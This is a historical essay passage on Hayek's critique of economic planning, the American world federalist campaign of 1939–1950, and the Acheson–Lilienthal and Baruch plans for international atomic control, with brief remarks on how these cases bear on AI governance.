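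Hayek answered that Parliament can supervise officials only when it has told them what to aim for. If it delegates a task because its members disagree about the aim, the officials have to choose for it, and they can defend any part of the plan as essential to the whole. Parliament may then expose some abuses, but in practice it must accept or reject the plan as a package. This is a serious objection to a single plan for everything, but it has less force against a government that plans railways one year and hospitals the next. Mannheim never explained which kind of planning he imagined Parliament controlling.

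James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, claimed in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that production executives, engineers and state administrators were already replacing capitalists as the ruling class everywhere. Unlike Veblen, who had hoped that engineers would run industry for the public, Burnham expected the managers to run it for themselves, using state ownership to control what they did not personally own. He saw Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Roosevelt's America as different stages of the same change, and predicted that three great managerial states would divide the world.

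Orwell criticized Burnham's theory in a 1946 essay. He agreed that power was passing to small groups, and he borrowed Burnham's three superstates for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But Burnham had wrongly predicted that Germany would win the war and would not attack Russia until it had beaten Britain. Orwell noticed that Burnham always expected current trends to continue, and attributed this to a worship of power. He added that Hitler's attack on Russia was the kind of blunder rulers are most likely to make when public opinion cannot restrain them. The Industrial Party trial is also evidence against Burnham's theory, because it shows that Soviet managers were at the mercy of a political party. In 1947 Burnham turned to a different subject, publishing a book about what the United States should do with its atomic monopoly.

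### What happened after the war

Hayek's fears about British socialists had some basis. In 1932 Harold Laski, a political scientist who later chaired the Labour Party, asked whether a Labour government introducing socialism "can risk the overthrow of its measures" at the next election. Labour won power in 1945, after Churchill claimed during the campaign that it would need some kind of Gestapo. It nationalized about a fifth of the economy, including coal, the railways and electricity, and kept many wartime controls. In 1947 it took powers to direct workers into particular jobs, but it used them on very few people and gave them up in 1950. It lost the 1951 election and left office, and the Conservatives sold most of the steel industry back to private owners.

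The Swedish Social Democrats led the government almost continuously from 1932 to 1976. They left most industry in private hands, taxed heavily and spent the money on pensions, health care and other services. When they lost the 1976 election, they too gave up power peacefully. But democracy did not prevent experts from coercing people. Between 1935 and 1975, doctors sterilized about 63,000 Swedes under laws that parliament had passed. Most were women, and many were sterilized under pressure.

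France came closer to a national plan. Jean Monnet's planning commission, set up in 1946, had a staff of a few dozen and set targets for coal, electricity, steel, cement, transport and farm machinery. Employers, trade unionists and officials worked out the details in joint committees. The commission could not give orders to private firms, but it influenced who received loans and American aid, so firms had good reason to cooperate. Parliament never voted on the plan, much as Hayek would have expected. But deputies could still bring down governments, and often did, and firms still relied on prices when buying and selling. The planners took some of their methods from Vichy's industrial committees, but had no dictator to enforce them.

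None of these countries became a dictatorship, but Hayek had not said that a welfare state leads to tyranny. *The Road to Serfdom* accepts a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing, and calls the case for state help with insurance against sickness and accident "very strong". Caldwell argues that its target was full socialism, in which the state owns the means of production, and that its prediction is untested because no electorate has ever voted for such a system. Countries that did try full socialism, such as the Soviet Union and North Korea, were unfree, but they do not prove the prediction either, since they were dictatorships before they began to plan.

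Caldwell's defence leaves out the book's argument that planning was hard to stop halfway. According to The National Interest's *Hayek's Slippery Slope*, Hayek believed no mixture of competition and planning could be stable. He thought that once a government directly controlled more than half of the national income, as the German authorities had in 1928, it indirectly controlled almost the whole of economic life.

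Alves and Meadowcroft (2014), in *Hayek's Slippery Slope, the Stability of the Mixed Economy*, tested Hayek's argument on ten Western countries. Public spending grew, as Hayek expected, and settled at roughly 40 to 60 per cent of national income. Yet all ten countries received the highest possible ratings for political rights and civil liberties. Much of the spending consisted of pensions and benefits, which people use as they like, so it gave governments far less control than Hayek had assumed. Alves and Meadowcroft conclude that the mixed economy has been more stable than either laissez-faire or totalitarian rule, and that most totalitarian regimes began with a sudden seizure of power. The British government's removal of many of its controls within six years also counts against Hayek's description of planning as a process that pushes governments further than they mean to go, although his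 admirers can say that his warning helped to stop the slide.

### A federation that can say no

Hayek thought international planning would be much worse than planning within one country. People will make sacrifices for neighbours whose lives they can imagine, but he doubted that a Norwegian fisherman would give up a better living to help a Portuguese one. Without shared ideas of fairness, the planners would have to rely on force, and he expected the strongest countries to supply that force and use it to serve their own interests.

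Hayek also rejected Mitrany's remedy of giving separate bodies authority over separate tasks. *The Road to Serfdom* warns that anyone who controlled the world's supply of a raw material such as petrol or tin could make or ruin entire industries and even countries. Hayek gave air transport as another example, which Griffin's World Airways would have monopolized. Outsiders could hardly challenge the controllers, because they could justify almost any decision as a technical necessity. ICAO avoids this danger because it owns nothing and governments can depart from its standards. The coal and steel community had real powers, but a court and an assembly could check them. This is close to what Hayek demanded when he objected to economic bodies "not subject to a superior political power".

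In the last chapter, Hayek proposed a federation whose government could stop its members from harming one another but could not tell them how to use their resources. Its powers, he wrote, would be "mainly of a negative kind". It could block trade restrictions, for instance, and fixed laws would bind it as well as the member states.

A power to veto can still be sweeping. Hayek's imaginary tin controller has such a power, since no country can start a new industry without his permission. The federation differs in that it would apply general rules known in advance, while the controller decides each case as he thinks best. This distinction works well for tariffs but less well for a danger that changes quickly. Lawmakers cannot write precise rules for weapons or machines that nobody has yet invented, so officials will have to use their judgement.

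Hayek admitted that the federation would need to be very powerful to enforce its laws, and he relied on its constitution to prevent tyranny. He wanted it to start small, perhaps with only part of Western Europe, because he thought the League of Nations had become weak by trying to include the whole world. Wars between such federations would remain possible, but he accepted that risk because he thought the measures needed to abolish war altogether "may well be worse than even war itself". He thought many of the claims campaigners made for a world federation were "extremely silly", but he agreed with them that international law would mean little until some authority could enforce it.

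## The campaign for world federation, 1939–1950

Hayek's limited federation resembled what many Americans were already campaigning for. Between 1939 and 1950, the campaign for world federation attracted tens of thousands of paying members and won the support of many state legislatures and about a fifth of Congress. The federalists wanted a written constitution and an elected legislature, whereas H. G. Wells had wanted an unelected elite to build the world state.

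### Laws for people, treaties for states

The American newspaper correspondent Clarence Streit covered the League of Nations from Geneva for most of the 1930s. In *Union Now*, Streit (1939) blamed the League's failures on the fact that its members were governments. Only a government could break such a league's rules, and the league could respond only by coercing a whole country, including people who had opposed the violation. In what Streit called a union, individuals elect the lawmakers, the laws apply to individuals, and the courts punish only the people who break them.

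If a treaty forbids bombers and a minister secretly orders some, a league can blockade or attack his country, but this will hurt millions of people who knew nothing about the bombers and probably rally them behind him. A union can instead send police to arrest the minister and the factory manager. Alexander Hamilton used this argument in 1787 against the Articles of Confederation, under which Congress could ask the thirteen states for money but could not tax their citizens.

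Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, argued in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that war breaks out wherever groups with no law above them come into contact, whatever their religion or economic system. In his account, barons and cities fought one another until a higher authority took over their sovereignty, and then nations fought instead. A treaty fixes terms that suited its signatories when they signed it, but their needs and strength keep changing. A legislature can amend a law by majority vote, without a war. Reves therefore expected alliances, disarmament agreements and even an international police force to fail as long as nations stayed sovereign.

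The Spectator (1947) noted that Reves's book became a great success only after Hiroshima, and suggested that frightened and guilty readers had found a scapegoat in the nation-state. Fear may explain the sales, but it does not refute the argument. Enforcement is a more serious problem. Police can arrest a minister only if his country's army lets them, so this kind of law could work only if nations disarmed first or the union had stronger forces than they did. Lord Davies had faced the same problem with his international police. Reves's history also leaves out civil wars, which happen under a single sovereign.

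### Democracies first, or everyone at once

Streit wanted to begin with fifteen democracies: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the four larger Nordic countries. Their union would control citizenship, defence, trade, money and communications, and each member would run its other affairs. None of the fifteen had fought another for more than a century, he wrote, and together they controlled over 60 per cent of war materials such as oil, steel and copper. They could therefore cut their armaments and still be too strong for Germany, Italy and Japan to attack.

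The union would admit any country that became a democracy and guaranteed a minimum bill of rights. Streit expected the citizens of dictatorships to overthrow their rulers so they could join, and the union eventually to cover the world. He insisted that the union was not aimed against anyone. Of the federalists' plans, his most closely resembles a coalition of democracies with a lead in AI.

Universalists, who wanted to invite every nation from the start, did not think outsiders would trust such a powerful bloc. One universalist group published a pamphlet against Streit called *Union now for peace or war?* (1941). The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought any post-war order would have to include countries with many kinds of government, and called a federation limited to democracies "fantastic" (Niebuhr (1942)). Streit could reply that a dictator's delegates would vote as he told them, so a universal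 legislature would not really represent the people of the world.

Streit's plan was less democratic than it looked. The fifteen countries had nearly 300 million citizens but governed almost half the world's people, so the union would have started with more than two colonial subjects for every citizen. The Spectator (1939) noted that Streit had included the British dominions but not India. George Orwell, in a July 1939 review, objected that the union would only strengthen the system by which rich countries exploited their colonies.

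By the end of June 1940, German armies had overrun five of the fifteen democracies that Clarence Streit's *Union Now* had proposed to federate. On 16 June, Churchill's government offered France a complete union with Britain, with joint citizenship and a single war cabinet, but most French ministers rejected the idea and the French government fell that evening. After Hiroshima, most American federalists wanted a federation open to all countries, because one without the Soviet Union could not stop it from building atomic bombs.

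### The Chicago constitution

In September 1945, soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, scholars at the University of Chicago began planning a Committee to Frame a World Constitution. Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, was its president, and the exiled Italian writer G. A. Borgese was its secretary. Another member was Rexford Tugwell, a former adviser to Roosevelt. In a discussion reprinted in The Great Ideas' *The Making of World Government* (2023), he described the United Nations as "periodic meetings among entirely sovereign nations" and said that only a real government could control the bomb.

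After about two years of work, Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues (1948), in *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, proposed a "Federal Republic of the World" with these main institutions:

| Institution | How its members are chosen | Term | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Convention | Direct election, one delegate per million people | Meets for 30 days every three years | Elects the President, Council and Tribune |
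| Council | Convention elects 99 members, nine from each of nine regions and 18 from anywhere | Three years, renewable | Makes laws |
| President | Convention | Six years, once only | Heads the executive |
| Grand Tribunal | President appoints 60 justices | Fifteen years | Judges disputes under world law |
| Tribune of the People | Convention | Three years, no second consecutive term | Defends individuals and minorities |
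| Chamber of Guardians | President and six Council members, whom the Council and Tribunal elect | Three years for the six | Commands the armed forces |

The nine regions would have kept the most populous countries from dominating the Council. China, Korea and Japan together had more than four times as many people as the United States, but their region would have had the same nine seats as the American one. Each region was to nominate 27 candidates, and the whole Convention would choose nine of them, so support from other regions would have helped a candidate.

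The Tribune, an unusual safeguard, could challenge violations of rights before the Grand Tribunal and require the Supreme Court, a smaller body drawn mostly from the Grand Tribunal, to review a decision. The office went to the eligible candidate who came second in the voting, and he had to come from a different region than the President.

The President held a great deal of power for a system of limited government. He appointed the justices, presided over them as Chief Justice and chaired the Guardians. Removing him required three quarters of both the Council and the Grand Tribunal, so 16 of the 60 justices could keep him in office. He would normally appoint 24 justices during his term. The Council could veto his choices by a two-thirds vote, but he could override the veto with the support of two thirds of the justices. He had to leave after six years, however, whereas Howard Scott's Continental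 Director could have stayed until he retired.

The constitution prohibited discrimination, forced labour except for convicted criminals, unfair trials and arbitrary searches, and it guaranteed freedom of speech, assembly and travel. The government could suspend these three freedoms in an emergency that threatened the republic's unity. The Guardians had to propose the emergency, and two thirds of both the Council and the Grand Tribunal had to approve it. It lapsed after six months unless all three bodies agreed again, so 34 Council members could end it by refusing to renew it.

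The controls on the Guardians were weaker. No serving officer could be a Guardian, no region could have more than two of the seven votes, and in normal times the Council had to approve the military budget. But the Guardians had the final say on technical and strategic decisions and could keep those decisions secret. If four of the seven expected sedition in a colleague's region, he lost his seat unless the other Guardians voted unanimously to keep him. A majority could therefore use a suspected revolt to remove the region's representative from the body that would decide whether to send troops there.

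### How much power did peace require?

The Chicago government would have done far more than prevent war. It could levy taxes, issue money, approve immigration laws and buy out international monopolies. A Planning Agency of 21 presidential appointees would draw up its budget and judge the "social usefulness" of development projects. The Council could reject only whole sections of that budget, which is close to the choice Hayek expected planners to give parliaments. The world government would also keep some territories "immature for self-government" under its administration.

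Hutchins and his colleagues wanted these powers because they believed peace depended on justice. In another discussion published by The Great Ideas (2022), Tugwell said that people had begun to see "faulty organization" as the only obstacle to something like Utopia. He doubted that a world constitution could last if it ignored the pressure this belief created.

The largest campaigning organization, the United World Federalists, wanted a much more limited world government. SNAC's *United World Federalists (U.S.)* (2016) records that the organization formed when five groups merged at Asheville, North Carolina, on 23 February 1947, and that its full name ended with "For World Government With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War". Under this minimal plan, the world government would control weapons, maintain a police force and try individuals who broke the law on armaments. Nations would keep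 their own economic systems, immigration laws and social policies.

Minimalists feared that each additional power would give some country another reason to stay out. Americans might reject a world immigration law, and the Soviet government would certainly reject one that protected private business. The Chicago group could ask why poor countries should help to police a world that kept them poor. The minimalists had the better chance of agreement, though even their government would have been powerful. Its inspectors would have needed access to mines, factories and laboratories in every country to be sure that nobody was making atomic bombs, and this demand was already dividing the governments negotiating over atomic energy.

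The federalist Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, sees AI as a way to enforce law on individuals in far greater detail. He argues that it might identify the few dangerous people and leave everyone else freer, or it might produce a worse totalitarianism than any before. The same records of people's actions could serve either purpose, so a short list of powers is not enough to limit a government.

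### The size of the campaign

The United World Federalists grew quickly. Yoder's *The United World Federalists* gives the five founding groups about 18,000 members in 1947 and the organization 45,000 members in 720 chapters by 1949. *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) puts the total at nearly 50,000. Members paid three dollars a year, so these figures are more credible than the quarter of a million members that technocrats had claimed.

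Counts of state resolutions vary. According to Yoder, Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina lawyer who travelled from one state capital to another, had persuaded sixteen legislatures by 1948. PeaceVoice's *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (2022) counts 23, and Wofford and Daley say that more than half of the 48 legislatures passed one between 1941 and 1951. The resolutions committed the states to nothing. Joining a world government would have required amending the United States Constitution. The Harvard Crimson's *World Federalists Support State Bill* reported that Massachusetts legislators held a six-hour hearing in March 1950 on a proposal to ask Congress for such an amendment.

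In a 1946 Gallup poll, 52 per cent of Americans favoured replacing national armed forces with an international police force, and 24 per cent opposed it. Two years later, a Roper poll found 63 per cent in favour of an American effort to turn the United Nations into a strong federation. Neither poll measured how many Americans would have let a foreign majority overrule Congress. Connecticut voters backed the federalists by 130,548 to 11,467 in a November 1948 referendum. Nearly 900,000 people in the state voted for president on the same day, so the referendum result mostly reflects the views of those who cared enough to answer, or had the chance.

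In June 1949 members of Congress introduced House Concurrent Resolution 64, which would have made it a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy to develop the United Nations into a world federation. Wofford and Daley count 91 sponsors in the House and 21 in the Senate, or about a fifth of each chamber. Yoder gives slightly higher figures. The sponsors included two future presidents, John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. The resolution would have stated a policy without creating any institution or binding the president, which made it easy to sponsor.

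### Decline after 1949

President Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. On 1 October Mao Zedong proclaimed a communist government in China. On 12 and 13 October the House Committee on Foreign Affairs held its hearings, published as *To seek development of the United Nations into a world federation* (1950).

The federalists reasoned that a second nuclear power made world law more urgent, but most Americans concluded that they needed more weapons and allies. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) dates the movement's decline from the failure of the atomic negotiations in late 1946, after which neither superpower would trust a world government while the other had the bomb or could soon build one. The diplomatic opportunity may have disappeared then, but popular support lasted longer, since the United World Federalists more than doubled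 their membership between 1947 and 1949.

The federalists also disagreed over strategy. Supporters of Senate Concurrent Resolution 56 wanted to strengthen the United Nations and eventually turn it into a world government (Pointer 2019). Streit's allies backed a rival measure, *The Atlantic Union Resolution*, which proposed to build on the new North Atlantic alliance and cited the success of federal government in the United States, Canada and Switzerland. Neither chamber of Congress voted on the federalist resolutions. A third group wanted to bypass governments. Farmer's *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950* proposed that voters elect one delegate per million people to write a world constitution, but few of the people who attended the Geneva meeting that winter had been elected.

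North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The Security Council could call for military help only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and the United States supplied most of the foreign troops. Federalists could point to the war as proof that the world needed a proper police force. But the war had also turned the United Nations into one side's military coalition, and the United World Federalists increasingly defended it as a means of restraining the Soviet Union.

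Anti-communists attacked the federalists as disloyal, and several state legislatures withdrew their resolutions. Moscow radio called Cord Meyer, the organization's first president, "the fig leaf of American imperialism". Yoder blames the federalists for losing their nerve and competing to sound patriotic instead of attacking nationalism in both the United States and the Soviet Union. A bolder campaign might have kept more of its members, but it is hard to see how it could have changed Soviet policy. Stalin would have had to let foreign inspectors into his country and accept a legislature that communists could not control.

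### Can a constitution create a community?

Niebuhr made the most influential criticism of the campaign. In "The Illusion of World Government" (April 1949, excerpted in Foreign Affairs' *What Was the Liberal Order?*, 2017), he accused its supporters of assuming that the world could have a government because it needed one. He argued that people in a community respect one another's rights before anybody writes a legal code, and that police can enforce laws only when most people obey them willingly. He called the habits and loyalties that make this possible "social tissue", and argued that a constitution could not create them because it could not work without them. The American churchman Richard Fagley likewise argued in *World Government vs. World Community* that a world monopoly of power would not bring a just peace unless people already shared basic values.

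Federalists answered that institutions also shape loyalties. The philosopher Susanne Langer wrote in *World Law and World Reform* that "our interests are global, our consciences are tribal". In her view, people direct their moral feelings towards political institutions, which still represent the old separateness of nations. A world institution would give those feelings a new object. Many federalists added that law does not require affection, since neighbours who dislike each other can still take a dispute over a fence to court.

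Both sides appealed to the founding of the United States. Streit saw thirteen quarrelling states that had replaced a feeble league with a successful union. *The Spectator*'s reviewer pointed out that the American states had only three million people and had been independent for less than a dozen years, whereas Streit's democracies were populous, spoke different languages and lay on four continents. Niebuhr thought that fighting a common enemy had bound the Americans together before they wrote their Constitution, and that it took a civil war to prove the union permanent. That war is also a problem for Streit's theory of law, because when officials in eleven states rejected federal authority together, Lincoln could not simply arrest them and had to fight their armies.

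The theologian Schubert Ogden disputes part of Niebuhr's history. He argues that the American union began before the fighting, with a people already bound together when they declared independence. This correction strengthens Niebuhr's main point, because it suggests the community was older than he thought. A federalist could still reply that the Declaration of Independence was itself a political act, and that the Congress that issued it had helped turn colonists into a nation.

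Later federations support both sides. India has held together under its 1950 federal constitution despite its many languages, but its people had already shared a long independence movement. The West Indies Federation, which began in 1958 with a common language and legal tradition, collapsed in 1962 after Jamaicans voted to leave. The European Coal and Steel Community helped former enemies trust one another, yet its members would not merge their armies. Institutions seem to strengthen a community that has begun to form. The United States and the Soviet Union had no comparable bond in 1949, and a world federation would have required them to give up their weapons first.

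According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Niebuhr himself had concluded by about 1960 that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, but he still had no idea how to persuade the superpowers to create one.

### Why the federalists stayed democratic

The campaign did not drift towards authoritarian rule, mainly because its members tried to win power by persuading people. They needed votes in state legislatures, in Congress and finally in other countries, and threats would have lost them those votes. Howard Scott's technocrats, by contrast, waited for the economy to collapse and expected the collapse to bring them to power. The federalists argued in public, belonged to competing organizations and could replace their leaders. Their admiration for the American founders also made them think about how rulers abuse power. Even the ambitious Chicago draft set terms of office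 and gave citizens a defender against the government.

Nobody knows whether these safeguards would have worked, because the federalists never governed. Immanuel Kant had warned in the eighteenth century that the subjects of a world tyranny would have no foreign state to rescue or shelter them. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* describes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's reply that a world government would be less tempted to become a tyranny because it could not use foreign enemies to justify conscription or censorship. But rulers can find enemies at home, as Wells's Air Dictatorship did, and the Chicago constitution would have let the government restrict free speech to preserve the republic's unity.

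Some federalists were more willing to coerce outsiders than to coerce one another. Streit would have left colonial subjects without a vote at the start, and Lovin quotes Niebuhr's remark that much enthusiasm for world government was "explicitly anti-Russian". Cord Meyer later acquired unaccountable power at the CIA, which he joined in 1951 and where he arranged secret payments to the National Student Association and other American groups.

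## The plan for an international atomic authority, 1944–1949

Even the federalists' minimal world government would have depended on inspectors. In early 1946 five advisers to the State Department concluded that inspection alone could not stop a government from secretly making atomic bombs. They recommended that an international body own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. That June the United States proposed a harsher version of their plan to the United Nations. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

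### Early warnings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw an atomic arms race before anyone had built a bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt suspected that he might be a security risk. In September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Few officials thought seriously about control until after Hiroshima.

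In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee to prepare the American position, and it gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company.

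### Why inspection was not enough

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which reactors make from the common form. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) considered this lucky, because whoever controlled uranium could control the bomb. They did not expect anyone to release energy by fusing hydrogen in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a bomb six years later. But a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so building one still required uranium.

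Lilienthal's group first considered, then rejected, a plan to let governments run their own reactors, have them promise not to make bombs, and send inspectors to check. Producing atomic power and making a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to discover what a plant's owners intended. A single plant for separating uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. Able scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research might fail to recognize a new process. Each government would also have a reason to cheat first if it feared that a rival was cheating.

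Suppose a country mines 1,000 tons of uranium a year and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of it. The missing ten tons would contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the Hiroshima bomb did. The inspectors could not tell whether someone had stolen the uranium or made a bookkeeping error.

Barnard and colleagues wanted a system that did not depend on judging motives. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all uranium and thorium mines and run the refineries, separation plants and large reactors. Opening a uranium mine outside the Authority, for any reason, would be a violation and a "red light" to other countries. The Authority would also have the sole right to study atomic explosives, so that it would know as much as any violator. Governments and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. Eventually they could operate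 power stations with fuel leased from the Authority.

This last concession depended on "denaturing", or mixing the fuel with another isotope so that it could run a power station but not explode. The consultants admitted that a capable country could reverse the process, but thought it would take two or three years to turn one power station's fuel into a few bombs. Within two weeks of the report's publication, so many questions had arisen that General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, called in leading scientists to discuss them (US State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative fix that history has not borne out. Without it, the Authority would have had to run the power stations too, or rely on the kind of inspection that Lilienthal's group distrusted.

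Because the Authority would have no army strong enough to defend its plants, it would spread them among countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would warn the others, who could then take over the plants on theirs. The American delegate to the United Nations later estimated that a country might need a year to make a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan therefore offered early warning and a roughly equal start in a race for the bomb, but it could not prevent one. Countries without a plant would have had to rely on those that had one. The Authority would also have had to build plants capable of making bomb material in countries that had none, including the Soviet Union, so if the plan collapsed, it could have left more countries close to a bomb than before.

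### Baruch and Gromyko

President Truman wanted a delegate whom Congress and conservatives would trust, and chose Bernard Baruch, the financier who had led the War Industries Board in 1918. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and changed it in several ways. He presented his version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a different plan.

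| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns or leases uranium mines and runs all dangerous plants | Authority runs dangerous plants but leaves more mining and refining to private firms | No international owner |
| American bombs | Production stops at some later stage | Production stops, and existing bombs go, once control is working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
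| Inspection | Mostly a by-product of the Authority's own work | Similar, with free access for its staff and an early survey of raw materials | A committee under the Security Council, with little detail |
| Punishment | No fixed penalties; other countries respond to the warning | Swift and certain penalties for five kinds of violation | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Veto | No proposal to change it | No veto to protect a violator | Veto remains |

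Baruch listed five violations, ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work. He wanted courts to try individuals, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg, as well as states. The federalists also wanted world law to apply to individuals, but Baruch relied on the great powers to enforce it. Gromyko called making atomic bombs a crime against humanity but would have left each government to judge the crime on its own territory.

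The loudest argument was over the permanent members' veto in the Security Council. Baruch told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the veto made no practical difference. Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could do whatever they thought necessary, including go to war, and a veto would not stop them. But the veto still gave some protection to the Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the United Nations. Without it, a majority could find the Soviet Union guilty on weak evidence and present an attack on the country as law enforcement.

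### Who would move first?

The United States had bombs, the plants that made them and the people who knew how to make them to bargain with, while the Soviet Union had secrets. Wallace compared the Soviet Union to a card player with only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. In his view, Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on with the game.

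Suppose a treaty has four steps. First, every country lets the Authority survey its uranium. Second, the United States shares its technical knowledge. Third, the Authority takes over the plants and builds more abroad. Finally, the United States gives up its bombs. If the treaty collapses after the first step, the Americans still have their bombs and now know where the Soviet mines are, and perhaps the laboratories and factories too. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have walked away and lost little.

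If the Americans had destroyed their bombs first, as Gromyko proposed, and the treaty had then collapsed, they could have rebuilt the bombs with the plants and engineers they still had. But for some months they would have faced a much larger Soviet army in Europe without the weapon they were counting on, and they would not have known whether Soviet scientists had been making one in secret.

Negotiators could try to divide the concessions into small, equal steps, but it is hard to weigh a map of Soviet factories against a number of American bombs. The United States could also reverse its concession by reassembling the bombs, while the Soviet Union could not take back the locations of its factories once inspectors had seen them. Information detailed enough to reassure the United States would also have helped its air force choose targets.

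Under the terms that Baruch proposed in December, the Atomic Energy Commission would also decide when each step was complete. Gromyko (1946) sent these terms to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. Ten of the Commission's twelve members later voted with the United States. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

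The American offer was generous, because no rival had forced the United States to give up its monopoly. Acheson's committee accepted that even the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. But the consultants reassured American readers that the United States would still lead in atomic weapons if the plan collapsed before completion. The report was on public sale for twenty cents, so Soviet officials could read that reassurance too.

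American actions gave them other reasons for doubt. The United States went on making bombs and exploded two of them at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Some Americans and Britons wanted to use the monopoly to force Soviet acceptance. Groves was secretly trying to corner the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of its output. The Americans also had reason to hide how few bombs they had. One war-planning committee assumed in January 1946 that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, but the whole country had about seven.

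### Ten votes and two abstentions

In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which uses cables from Stalin's files, shows that the Soviet position on inspection was changing at the same time. Skobel'tsyn had warned that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved Molotov's proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and in December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make daily decisions by majority vote. He still insisted on keeping the veto over punishment and wanted an early treaty banning the bomb.

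Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. On 30 December the commission adopted its report, which included his main principles, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Polish delegate, Oskar Lange, asked for more conciliation. He was the economist who had argued that socialist planners could find prices by trial and error. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) called the vote a triumph for the American plan and described the veto as the only major disagreement. This was too hopeful, because the commission could only make recommendations. Carrying them out required the agreement of the Soviet Union, which had a veto in the Security Council.

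OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a "dead letter" by early 1947. That year Oppenheimer asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks. In June the Soviet Union proposed periodic inspection of plants that governments would still own. The Western majority refused because Lilienthal's group had rejected nearly the same arrangement. By the summer of 1948 most of the commission supported an American proposal to suspend its work, and the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, objected in the UN Security Council. That autumn the Soviet Union suggested that a ban on atomic weapons and a treaty on control take effect simultaneously. This partly solved the problem of who would move first, but it left the dangerous plants in national hands, and the majority again refused.

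On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, four years and six weeks after the first American test. From late 1945 Groves had usually predicted that this would take twenty years. His forecast affected the bargaining, because Americans who expected their monopoly to last twenty years had less reason to trade it away than if they had expected it to last four.

### The agency that governments accepted

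In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union was sceptical but joined the negotiations, partly to prevent the United States from dominating the field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that they are not diverting civilian material to weapons, but it doesn't run their mines or power stations. It can report violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

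Governments had thus adopted roughly the system that Lilienthal's group thought hopeless, in which countries ran their own plants and international inspectors checked them. The group's fears proved partly right. Iraq hid a bomb programme from the agency until the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, eighty years after Hiroshima only nine countries had nuclear weapons, though dozens had run reactors. Alliances and domestic politics account for much of this restraint, but inspection was more useful than the group expected. The agency also had an easier task than the proposed Authority, since it never tried to disarm the United States or the Soviet Union.

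### Nine lessons from one case

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for its bearing on later technologies, including AI, although they list many differences between AI and the bomb. Some campaigners now call for a "Baruch Plan for AI". Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons:

1. Governments may take up radical plans after a shock. A terrible war and a frightening weapon turned a scheme that would once have looked naive into American policy.
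2. Supporters have different motives and change their minds. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted political concessions before sharing atomic information with the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he was proposing a direct agreement without them.
3. Hard-headed believers in national power may be needed to get a plan adopted, but they may not stay committed to it. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946.
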